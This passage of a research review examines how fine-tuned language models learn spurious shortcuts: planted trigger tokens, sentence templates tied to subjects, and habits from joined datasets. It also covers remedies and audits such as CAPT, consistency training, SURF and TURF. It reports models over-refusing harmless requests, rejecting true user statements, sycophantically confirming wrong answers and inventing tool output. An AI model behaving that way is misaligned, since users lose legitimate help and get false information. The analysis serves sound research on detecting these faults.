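For film reviews with a = 0.96, the formula allows a gap of at most one point, so Llama-3-8B's gaps of 0.8 to 0.95 points are compatible with a model that follows the token whenever it appears. On a dataset of five-way commonsense questions, the limit is 10 points, and the smallest model's gap was about 10 at every rank from 16 up. Higher ranks may have narrowed the gap on film reviews partly by leaving fewer errors to correct. Putting the token in texts of the opposite class is a better test, and the model that failed it badly had the highest rank in the study.

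Avoiding LoRA doesn't solve the problem. When Mateos Salles and colleagues trained all the weights of five models on film reviews, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points. A 24-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA had a gap of 12.3 points, so size alone didn't prevent it either. The training objective may matter more. Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, reports that CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions, were robust to similar planted signals, and attributes this to their contrastive loss.

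### Grammar correction, paraphrasing and attention

Automatic grammar correction does not reliably remove planted tokens, even ones as out of place as a date in the middle of a sentence about acting. Mateos Salles and colleagues planted names and figures such as "Harvard" and "$5" in film reviews and ran grammar-correction tools over them. Roughly 70% to 95% of the planted tokens remained, depending on the tool and the dataset. These tools repair grammar while keeping the writer's words, so they are unlikely to delete a correctly spelled name.

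Paraphrasing the training data did better. In one experiment, each class of film review had its own planted token, and a language model rewrote the training reviews before a smaller model learned from them. Adding misleading tokens to test reviews then manipulated 18.8% of the predictions, compared with 50.1% without paraphrasing. The rewriting removed most HTML tags and exclamation marks, but it sometimes treated a planted name as part of the review's content. "Effective but too-tepid biopic Argentina" became "This biographical movie about Argentina is well-crafted but lacks passion." One paraphrasing model kept "Shakespeare" in 82% of reviews. In eight setups where more than 75% of the planted tokens remained after paraphrasing, manipulation succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

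Paraphrasing can also introduce a mismatch between training and use. Three models were trained on paraphrased reviews without planted tokens, then tested on original reviews. Two scored about the same as models trained on the originals, or slightly worse. The third scored 59.4%, compared with 78.7% after training on originals, but it scored 78.6% when the test reviews were paraphrased too.

Instead of cleaning the text, a developer can look for signs of a shortcut inside the trained model. A language model's attention weights determine how much it draws on each token of the input. If aᵢ is the share of attention on token i, the entropy

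H = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ

is high when attention is spread evenly and low when it falls on a few tokens. In a review with one planted date, Mateos Salles and colleagues measured an entropy of 6.6, against 7.6 in a review of the other class without a date. They suggest investigating a dataset if one class's attention entropy is consistently below 95% of the other's.

Concentrated attention is a useful warning sign of a shortcut, but the measurement needs a control for text length. Attention can spread more widely over a longer text, and in the paper's printed examples, the review without a planted token is the longer one. The measurements also come from the paper's smallest model. A shortcut based on a text's overall tone might not concentrate attention on any particular token.

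### Replacing the names that mislead a model

Causality-aware post-training (CAPT) removes potentially misleading content from the model's input instead of trying to make the model ignore it. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, developed it for reasoning problems in which the events mentioned are irrelevant to the logic. They represent such a problem as

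E → X ← S → Y

The events E and the logical structure S together produce the prompt X, but only S determines the answer Y. In the text a model has seen, certain events tend to accompany certain conclusions, so the model can learn to predict the answer from the events. Gui and Ji didn't plant these associations, which they attribute mainly to pretraining, but they built test questions in which the associations don't hold.

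CAPT splits the prediction into two steps:

1. **Event estimation.** A pretrained language model, guided by two or three human-annotated examples, identifies the events in the prompt.
2. **Event intervention.** The same model replaces the events with placeholders, and the program assigns random capital letters to these. "Husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1".

The model being fine-tuned then learns to reason about the letters. Because the assignment is random, no letter can become a reliable clue to the answer.

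Gui and Ji fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the logical reasoning dataset PrOntoQA. They tested it on ordinary questions, on "anti-sense" questions with events swapped to make implausible scenarios, and on "non-sense" questions with random strings for names. The table shows accuracy when the model was trained to give only the final answer.

| Training | Ordinary | Anti-sense | Non-sense |
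|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 100 examples | 99.8% | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| SFT, 90% of the dataset | 100% | 58.0% | 77.3% |
| CAPT, 100 examples | 89.0% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| CAPT, 90% of the dataset | 99.3% | 91.5% | 95.5% |

Ordinary SFT did no better on the anti-sense questions when it used most of the dataset instead of 100 examples. Including reasoning steps in the training responses raised accuracy on those questions from 61.5% to 70.8% with 100 examples, but CAPT without reasoning steps was still 13 points better. Gui and Ji say CAPT lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 3%, but the drop in the table was about 11 points with 100 examples, and 12 when the training included reasoning steps. The drop almost disappeared with the larger training set.

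In the multiple-choice experiment by Khan and colleagues, the model still followed misleading option names about half the time after letters were added to the training data as neutral names. CAPT also rewrites the test questions, so the fine-tuned model never sees the misleading names. This requires passing every user's prompt through a second model first, and it suits only tasks where the names don't matter. It would not work for a medical question that can't be answered once "chest pain" is replaced with B.

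CAPT may also help for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. On CLadder, a dataset of questions about causal inference, ordinary SFT on 100 examples with reasoning steps scored 68.0% on ordinary questions and 68.9% on anti-sense ones, so swapping the events did not lower the score. CAPT still raised these scores to 76.0% and 78.0%, perhaps because short symbols make a complicated problem easier to follow.

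### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training encourages a model to respond similarly when the prompt's wording or the sampling method changes. It seems like a natural way to reduce reliance on shortcuts, since an incidental feature shouldn't affect the answer. It also requires few or no human labels.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on restaurant reviews with a planted correlation. The design was inspired by research on inoculation prompting, which requests the unwanted behaviour during training. They kept only positive reviews that mentioned "ambiance" and negative reviews that didn't, and fine-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on about 2,000 of them. On 4,279 test reviews that broke the pattern, the models followed the shortcut only 40.3% of the time on average, although it had been right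 for every training example, presumably because they could already recognise positive reviews fairly well before fine-tuning.

Next, they applied seven kinds of consistency training to these models. Five use the model's own answers as training targets. One of these samples three answers and keeps the one the model gives the highest average log-probability per token. The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one plain and one with a misleading cue. One trains the model to give the same output for both prompts, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations.

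None of the seven methods reliably affected the shortcut. Of 173 runs on models of up to 20 billion parameters and a few larger ones, 49.7% reduced it, about what chance would produce. Matching outputs reduced the shortcut by 13.2 percentage points on average and matching activations increased it by 9.5, but the direction varied too much between runs for either result to be statistically significant. On the 70-billion-parameter models, nine of ten runs reduced the shortcut, and the average drop was 25.5 points. These runs used only two models and one random seed, so they are weak evidence that the methods work better on larger models.

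The failures probably occur because a model's answers can agree with each other whether it follows the shortcut or the intended rule. A model that calls every review mentioning ambiance positive will do so under many wordings and sampling methods, and training it on its own answers then repeats the mistake. Africa and Mani prove a related result for methods that select the highest-scoring of several answers. Selection makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and rarer if they are less likely to.

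The same study included another training set that fits the definition of a spurious correlation, though Africa and Mani classify it as sycophancy. In it, the model confirmed users' solutions to problems about greatest common divisors, and those solutions were always correct. "Confirm the correct answer" and "confirm the user's answer" therefore fit the data equally well. After about 20 such examples, the models agreed with wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. Consistency training reduced this rate in only 43 of 174 runs and usually increased it. Adding a few examples in which the model corrects a user's wrong answer would have provided counterexamples.

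### How much carries over to natural data

Planted correlations are usually stronger than natural ones. Few tokens in ordinary classification data come close to determining the label, whereas the date that Mateos Salles and colleagues planted always appeared with the same label. Their main result, in which one token controls nearly every prediction, therefore describes an extreme case. Web data could still produce a similar one. Mateos Salles and colleagues note that it often contains leftover HTML and inconsistent formatting, and if one source supplied most of a class, its markup could have the same effect as a planted token. The 10% contamination in the experiments by Shuieh and colleagues may be closer to typical data, but they had no uncontaminated control against which to measure its effect.

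Natural features are also harder to separate from the task. A developer can delete a planted date without losing anything, but deleting a word like "not" changes the meaning of the prompt, and a formal tone runs through every sentence. Africa and Mani raise the same concern about their own models. They induced the faults deliberately, so these models may be poor stand-ins for ones that acquire faults in ordinary training.

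Planted data is most informative when a remedy fails on it. Grammar correction left most of the stray names in place, even though they didn't belong in the sentences, so it is unlikely to remove a formal style that breaks no rule of grammar. A remedy's success is harder to extrapolate because it depends on the kind of feature. Paraphrasing removed markup more reliably than names, and it might work even better on tone, since a model can rewrite every prompt in the same style. That would remove the link between tone and response from the training data, but the fine-tuned model would have been trained on only one style, while its users would still write in many.

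## Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Like tone, sentence structure runs through a whole prompt. If the geography questions in a training set are phrased one way and the food questions another, the phrasing predicts the subject area, and a model can use it to guess what kind of answer to give. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues added such a correlation to training data, then checked whether models trained by other developers had learned similar ones.

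### Templates made of parts of speech

A syntactic template is a frequent sequence of part-of-speech tags, which record each word's grammatical role but not the word itself. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. In Shaib and colleagues' main example, a model answers "France" to both, although the second is meaningless.

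The example alone doesn't show that the model relied on grammar, because the nonsense sentence still contains "Paris", and a model that associates Paris with France would give the same answer. A better test keeps the city but uses a template from another subject area. If the answer changes, the template has some effect.

Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive in a subject area d, which they call a domain, when

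P(t | d) ≫ P(t)

That is, the template is much more common in that area than in the dataset as a whole.

### A training set with one template per relation

The researchers planted their correlation using facts from Wikipedia. Each fact has a subject, an object and a relation between them, such as a place and its country or an artwork and its genre. They gave each relation its own sentence template. For countries, the prompt might be "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply "France". They kept the sentences vague because a word like "located" would have revealed the subject area. The set had 21,606 examples, covering 10,225 subjects and 17 relations.

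They tested the models with five wordings, shown here for the country template:

| Wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Disfluent | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
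| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

Only the paraphrase changes the sequence of tags. For the cross-domain tests, the researchers put a subject into another relation's template, such as a place into the genre template, and still counted only the original object as correct.

They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, at three sizes. The table shows accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions, first with the relation's own template and then with another relation's template.

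| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonym | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonym | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Disfluent | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Scale did not remove the drop. With the exact wording, the smallest model lost 51 points and the largest lost 54. Earlier post-training didn't help much either, since the base versions lost 45 to 57 points. Larger models did better on paraphrases of the right template, but the largest still fell to 50% on paraphrases of the wrong one.

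The disfluent results don't fit the Paris example. Adam Zewe writes in MIT News that models often still gave the correct answer when the question was complete nonsense. In this experiment they did so at most 28% of the time with the right template, even counting the base versions. The disfluent questions had the same tag sequence as in training, so the sequence can't have been enough by itself. The models may have relied partly on function words. The synonym and antonym examples both keep "is", "to" and "a" from the original, whereas the disfluent one keeps only "to".

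Shaib and colleagues take the high antonym scores as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But the antonym example they print is a double negative. To "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be connected, so a model that understood the sentence could reasonably give the same answer.

A more basic problem with calling this correlation spurious is that, during training, the template was the best available clue to which relation the prompt was about. The sentences are so vague that nothing in "Catalonia has a fundamental association with" indicates whether to name a country, a continent or a type of region. When the researchers gave Catalonia the template for "instance of", the relation between a thing and its type, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". They scored this as an error, but "province" is close to a right answer for the relation that the template had indicated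 throughout training. Other errors make less sense, such as answering "Nintendo" to a prompt about Nintendo.

The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to treat a sentence pattern as an instruction. It is weaker evidence that the model would follow the pattern instead of answering an explicit question, such as which country Catalonia is in.

### The test on models trained by others

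For existing models, Shaib and colleagues used FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection that turns older datasets into prompts by inserting their examples into fixed sets of templates. Part of it is in the Tülu 3 data, on which OLMo-2 was fine-tuned. Their benchmark works as follows:

1. Insert each input, such as a tweet whose sentiment the model must label, into every available exact template.
2. Call a template in-domain for that input if the model answers correctly, and cross-domain if it does not. Drop inputs that the model gets right with every template.
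3. Rewrite the templates in the other four wordings, and compare accuracy between the in-domain and cross-domain groups.

High accuracy everywhere would suggest that the model has memorised which answers go with which inputs. If only the exact and synonym wordings do well in-domain, and all wordings do badly cross-domain, the model probably relies on particular words. If the model relies on syntax, in-domain accuracy should also be high on antonym and disfluent wordings.

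The table shows the results for synonyms on Sentiment140, a set of tweets, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations.

| Model | Sentiment140, in-domain → cross-domain | e-SNLI, in-domain → cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

OLMo-2's accuracy with synonyms also fell by 17 points on a news summarisation dataset and by 23 points on a commonsense dataset. But its in-domain accuracy on Sentiment140 was only 46% with antonyms and 15% with disfluent wording, which by the benchmark's criteria looks more like reliance on words than on syntax.

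Llama-4-Maverick is the exception. Its e-SNLI scores changed by at most four points in any wording, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorisation, although their abstract lists it among the affected models. On Sentiment140, its accuracy fell from 67% to 22% with antonyms but rose from 50% to 67% with paraphrases. Each Sentiment140 score may be an average of only six or nine results, because all four in-domain scores are multiples of one sixth and all four cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth.

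Shaib and colleagues call their findings for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. Of the models they compared, they could confirm this only for OLMo-2. They also report that learned associations with sentence patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### How much of the drop could come from selection

The benchmark sorts templates by whether the model has already succeeded with them, and this can produce a drop by itself. A model that labels a tweet correctly under one wording will probably do so under a near-synonym, whatever the reason for its success. Let E be 1 if the model is right with the exact wording and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the synonym. The reported drop is then

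P(S = 1 | E = 1) − P(S = 1 | E = 0)

If the two wordings are equally accurate overall, this difference equals the correlation between E and S. A drop of 37 points would mean a correlation of 0.37 between the results of two almost identical prompts, which is unsurprising for any model that makes more errors on some inputs than on others.

Suppose half the tweets are clear and half are ambiguous. A model labels clear tweets correctly 80% of the time and ambiguous ones 30% of the time, independently for each prompt and regardless of the template. If the benchmark uses five templates and drops the tweets the model labels correctly under all five, the model's accuracy would average 61% in-domain and 41% cross-domain. Clear tweets make up most of the in-domain group and ambiguous tweets most of the cross-domain group, so accuracy drops by 20 points even though the template has no effect.

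These numbers are invented, but the drop they produce is larger than OLMo-2's 15-point drop on e-SNLI and more than half of its 37-point drop on Sentiment140. The real effect could be larger, because a confusing phrase that makes the model fail on an exact template may also appear in the synonym version, and the model would then tend to fail on both. If the model always gave the same answer to both wordings, selection alone would produce a drop from 100% to 0%.

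Selection could therefore account for all of OLMo-2's drop, though the published scores don't show whether it does. It would also explain the large drops for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on templates they may never have seen in training. A drop isn't inevitable, since Llama-4-Maverick's success with the exact wording on e-SNLI hardly predicted its success with a synonym.

The synthetic experiment doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the templates themselves. For existing models, they could avoid it by classifying templates according to the training data, which is public for OLMo-2. They could also run the benchmark on a model that was definitely not trained on FlanV2 and see how much of the drop remained.

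*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) measures general sensitivity to wording with a simpler design. It evaluates 23 models on the original and reworded versions of every question, without first sorting questions by whether the model got them right. The rewordings include changes from active to passive voice. This comparison can't identify a link between syntax and subject area, but it could show how much ordinary sensitivity to wording the benchmark needs to allow for.

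### Whether more varied syntax would help

Shaib and colleagues recommend that developers vary the syntax within each subject area, but they did not train a model on such data. Zewe reports that they hoped to try a wider variety of templates later. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on data with varied syntax and then swaps templates between subject areas. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025), which studies how sentence structure contributes to errors in mathematics, also leaves training on varied syntax to future work.

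There is reason to doubt that variety within each area would be enough. Suppose a dataset has D equally large areas, each with k templates that no other area uses, all equally common. Then P(t | d) is 1/k and P(t) is 1/(kD), so the ratio between them is

P(t | d) / P(t) = D

The number of templates per relation does not affect the ratio. With 17 relations, the ratio is 17 whether each has one template or ten, and any template still identifies its relation with certainty. The ratio falls to 1 only if the areas share their templates and use them equally often. A general measure of dataset diversity could rise whether or not the ratio falls.

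The same problem can arise in ordinary instruction tuning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning with one template per dataset from fine-tuning with several, but in both cases the templates belong to a particular dataset. FlanV2 already has several templates for each task. Adding more could still help indirectly, since a model would have to learn many patterns to use the shortcut, and the content of the question might become easier to use. More templates could also help if their writers happened to use the same sentence patterns in different subject areas.

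The closest experiments concern how models learn individual facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. Some models saw each fact repeatedly in two fixed formats, while others saw 24 varied examples of it. Lenient grading accepted any answer that stated the relevant fact, while strict grading required the model to answer the question. After repetition, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy, which suggests that the models could often recite a fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

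The varied examples also spelled out some consequences of each fact, so they differed from the repeated statements in more than wording. To check whether this mattered, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 varied prompts that only asked for the fact or a paraphrase of it, and the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Training for longer on the repeated statements did not consistently improve how well the model applied the fact. This is good evidence that varied wording makes a fact more usable, but the experiment didn't tie any wording to a subject area.

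Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, came closer to testing shared templates. They trained tiny models from scratch on artificial sequences made from 100 facts and ten templates, varying how many templates each fact appeared in. They tested each fact in templates that the model had seen only with other facts. When each fact had very few templates, some models failed this test however long they trained. More variety slowed learning at first, so an intermediate amount worked best when training was short. It is uncertain whether these results apply to fine-tuning a large pretrained model.

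*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports that when each fact appeared 100 times in the pretraining data, spreading it over ten templates instead of one improved retention, but only marginally in larger models. This is consistent with the other, more favourable results, because a model can retain a fact and still fail to produce it when the prompt's pattern suggests another subject.

A direct test would need three versions of the same fine-tuning set: one with a single template for each relation, one with several templates used only for that relation, and one with the same templates shared among all relations. The prompts would also have to name the relation. If they were as vague as those in the synthetic dataset, a shared template would not indicate whether the answer for Paris should be "France" or "Europe".

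## Behaviours misapplied because training data is joined from separate sets

A FlanV2 template predicts a task because it belongs to a single dataset. The same thing happens on a larger scale when developers train a general assistant, because they usually join many datasets that each teach one behaviour, such as writing code, solving equations or correcting a false premise. A coding dataset contains few prompts for which code would be wrong, so it doesn't teach the model when not to write code. Anything else its prompts have in common can then become a cue for code. Murray and colleagues call this kind of training "chunky post-training" because the data comes in chunks, and they looked for the resulting failures in widely used commercial models.

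Language models can apply useful behaviours, such as correcting people, solving riddles and writing code, to the wrong prompts. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, replied that this was incorrect and then gave "5+8=13" as the correct answer. It had the right sum, so this wasn't a failure of arithmetic. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle in which the boy was a donkey. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") into a Python program.

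The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't confirm that joined datasets caused these particular failures. The evidence for that explanation comes from Tülu 3.

### How a feature comes to identify a dataset

Suppose dataset i makes up a share wᵢ of the mixture, and a fraction aᵢ of its prompts have some feature f. The share of all prompts with the feature that come from dataset i is then

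P(dataset i | f) = wᵢaᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼaⱼ

A feature can identify a dataset without being common in it, as long as it is rarer everywhere else. For example, LaTeX, the typesetting code for formulas, appears in 23% of the prompts in Tülu 3's NuminaMath set, which makes up 6.8% of the mixture, but in only 0.07% of those in the other maths sets. Even if the other maths sets together were ten times as large as NuminaMath, NuminaMath would supply 97% of the maths prompts with LaTeX.

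Sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, appears in 65% of NuminaMath's responses. Tülu 3 can't run Python, but it sometimes writes sympy code anyway and invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from a different maths dataset without changing the problems, Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong.

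Such traces might reveal which datasets a model was trained on. *idSCD* (2026) uses a classifier's learned associations between keywords and labels as a fingerprint to infer whether a given dataset was in the training mixture.

### Searching for failures with SURF

To find misapplied behaviours without access to a model's weights or data, Murray and colleagues built an automated search called SURF. It needs a rubric, a written description of the behaviour and of when it is inappropriate. The search then works as follows:

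1. Sample up to five prompt attributes, which are short descriptions such as "The query is in Russian". The pool of attributes comes from the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data.
2. Ask a language model to write a prompt that has all the sampled attributes. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
3. Send each prompt to the model under test, and have a judge, another language model, score the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure that a user would find unwarranted.
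4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute a weight equal to the summed scores of the kept prompts that contain it, and sample attributes in proportion to these weights in the next round.

If the kept prompts scored 90, 80 and 40, for example, an attribute that appeared in the first two would have a weight of 170 and would come up more than four times as often as one that appeared only in the third. The search runs for up to 20 rounds. Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel because each tends to end with a different group of attributes.

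On a rubric for wrongly contradicting the user, one model scored 91 for dismissing a question about Article 33 of China's Veterans' Law as a fabricated jailbreak attempt. Another model scored 73 for doubting a user's account of their PhD, partly because the names in it sounded generic.

Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the percentage that drew a response violating the rubric. "Analytic" means concentrating on a problem while ignoring something more important, such as the user's distress. "Maths" means using mathematical language where it is irrelevant, and "refusal" means declining a harmless request.

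| Model | Refusal | Analytic | Contradiction | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 12% | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 91% | 39% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 39% | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 63% | 23% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 60% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 100% | 85% | 47% | 13% |

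These rates are measured on 75 prompts that are among the worst the searches produced, so they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. At the typical settings, 15 searches of 20 rounds produce 108,000 prompts. A model that failed on only one in a thousand would still fail on 108, more than the 75 needed. The 100% for GPT-5.1 therefore means that the search could easily find harmless requests that the model refused, but it doesn't show that such refusals are common.

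Comparisons between models are also uncertain. A model may score low because it rarely misapplies the behaviour or because the search missed the prompts on which it does, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge for maths. The attributes came from Tülu 3's training prompts, so the search may have been better at finding Tülu 3's weaknesses than those of the other models. Opus 4.5 also served as a judge and might have rated its own answers too favourably, although it had the highest score for unnecessary code among the commercial models.

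### Resampling and rewording

A model's responses to the same prompt vary, so a search that keeps the worst responses will collect some flukes. To check, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, made 20 reworded versions of each, and sampled 100 responses to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, except for maths, and rewording lowered it only slightly. These prompts are unusual, but a user who sent one would have a substantial chance of seeing the failure.

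Haiku's arithmetic problem shows that a failure can persist through many changes to a prompt and disappear after others. The model wrongly rejected most small sums, except where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. Murray and colleagues then asked it 60 versions of the question "Is 2+5=7?", 20 times each. It answered no every time to 33 versions (including one that asked whether 2+5≠7, for which "no" is correct) and never to 16. It always answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?", and putting 2+5 in brackets also removed the error. The researchers found no clear pattern in the wording, so they couldn't identify the cue even though the error was reproducible.

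Most people use these models with a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, SURF found fewer failures, and they were much harder to reproduce. The instructions may tell the model to avoid some of these mistakes, but almost any preceding text may help. Tülu 3 rejected true statements less often when the researchers put unrelated exchanges before the question, or even examples of the model rejecting users' claims. The researchers suggest that Tülu 3 had learned the behaviour for a short question on its own, and that a longer prompt no longer resembled the training examples.

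The percentages in the table are for older models. All four companies have since released newer ones, and Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. SURF's code is public, so anyone with access to the new models could repeat the audit. Related searches have continued with WeirdChat, a catalogue of automatically discovered unexpected behaviours that the research organisation Transluce released in July 2026 (cited in *PosteriorBench*, 2026).

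According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty after deployment, and used the finding to improve the post-training of Opus 4.8. The increase in dishonesty may or may not have involved a spurious cue.

### Tracing a failure to the data with TURF

For Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues could look for the cause. Their second tool, TURF, starts by having a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. It groups the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters by meaning, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. Given a failure, it then does the following:

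1. One judge describes the bad response in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. A judge that has seen the rubric tends to offer descriptions like "didn't follow instructions", which are too general to match to training data.
2. Another judge, which has the rubric, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
3. For each of these, the program finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
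4. It counts how often each prompt cluster occurs among the corresponding prompts.
5. It names as the likely trigger whichever attribute of the failing prompt belongs to the cluster with the highest count.

For Tülu 3's habit of answering formal prompts with code, the cluster for formal and elaborate vocabulary received 831 of 1,000 hits.

The hit count estimates P(feature | behaviour), but a model that relies on a cue has learned something closer to P(behaviour | feature), so a low count does not rule out a strong correlation. Tülu 3, for example, sometimes says that the Allen Institute made other developers' language models. The cluster of prompts asking who created a model received only 212 hits, but the dataset contains only 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity. If each prompt counted at most once, about 96% of them taught the model to credit the institute, and none taught it when not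 to. Those 220 prompts made up about one in 4,300 of the dataset, but they were enough to cause the error.

A cluster with a high count can also describe a good reason for the behaviour. When a user asked for an explanation of the mergesort algorithm in ten words with no code, and the model gave a long answer with code, the top cluster was "mentions a programming concept", with 847 hits. Programming questions often call for code, but here the model failed to follow the user's explicit instruction.

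TURF therefore suggests a hypothesis, which somebody still has to test by changing the data.

Checking each response for correctness would miss most of the causes that Murray and colleagues found. For example, there is nothing wrong with a correct coding answer to a question that uses the word "elucidate". The one cause that better quality control would catch is that Tülu 3's data includes stories as answers to simple questions, such as one titled "Alex's Literary Adventure" in response to a parent asking how to get a child interested in reading. The trained model answered similar questions with fiction about 8% of the time.

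### Retraining on altered data

Murray and colleagues tested two of their explanations by retraining models on altered versions of the data. The first explanation concerned coconot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users and reject false premises. About 250 of these prompts are questions about when somebody invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The paired responses correct the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true attributions in the same format. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it denied that he had.

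The researchers varied the number of training examples that reject a false invention and, separately, the number that accept a true one. Either removing rejections or adding acceptances reduced the error. The models still rejected more than 90% of false attributions in every version, so these changes didn't remove the behaviour the developers wanted.

They then varied the number of false-invention examples, both with and without the rest of coconot. Removing the rest lowered the background rate at which models rejected true facts, so the other prompts, which teach disagreement in different formats, had evidently also contributed to the error. Deleting only the examples that most resemble a failure may therefore leave part of the cause in place.

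Murray and colleagues found the phrase "I hope it is correct" in more than 100,000 training examples, and it followed 93% of the two-part maths problems. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* traces the phrase to a formatting instruction that Tülu 3's developers gave to the model that generated the examples. The researchers trained models on different numbers of these problems, with and without the phrase. A model fine-tuned without the phrase never produced it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When the data contained both versions, more examples without the phrase made the model use it less often.

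Counterexamples work differently in these two experiments. If a fraction p of two-part problems end with the phrase, and nothing else in the problem predicts it, a model that uses it with probability q has an expected loss of

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = p. Mixing in an equal number of problems without the phrase would therefore tend to only halve how often the model uses it. The invention example differs because another feature, whether the claim is true, predicts the response. A model that already knows who invented the lightning rod can learn the intended rule from a few counterexamples. Where no such feature exists, the developer has to remove the unwanted response itself.

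Murray and colleagues report no general benchmark scores for the retrained models. The 250 invention prompts make up less than 0.03% of the mixture, so deleting them seems unlikely to hurt performance much on other tasks. Deleting all of coconot might, because it would also remove examples of useful disagreement. The phrase itself doesn't affect accuracy.

Restyling the logic questions as data extraction lowered Tülu 3's accuracy by 14% and made its answers 70% shorter on average, often a single word. Many of Tülu 3's extraction training examples use headings such as "Context:" and require a "YES" or "No" answer, but the restyled questions didn't require a short answer. The model had apparently learned to skip its reasoning in this format. A benchmark written in one style can therefore underestimate what a model can do, or overestimate how it will perform on questions in another style.

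### What later training does to the correlations

After SFT, Tülu 3's developers trained it with DPO and then with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Murray and colleagues didn't put their retrained models through these stages, but they compared the original model's released checkpoints. They tracked three learned habits: giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, omitting any introduction when a prompt contains "Write a Python function", and using a particular kind of maths solution when a question has a long framing. The habits generally didn't disappear, but each stage strengthened some and weakened others, and the researchers found no way to predict which.

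The invented sympy output also survived the RLVR stage, even though that stage included maths and invented calculations often lead to wrong answers. Success on the prompts used for reinforcement learning may not carry over to prompts with a different cue. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which a model saw identical questions under two formatting tags, and reinforcement learning on questions with one tag reduced its performance on the other to zero. The researchers built the model to behave this way, so the result shows that this can happen but not that it usually does.

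The effect of DPO may be easier to predict. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* describes a method that uses the preference data to forecast which behaviours DPO will amplify or suppress, with an R² of 0.9 against what the model learns. A developer could use it to check whether DPO is likely to strengthen a habit from SFT, and to identify the data responsible.

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is similarly persistent. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each training stage of Tülu 3 and two other open models. The table gives the results for Tülu 3.

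| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
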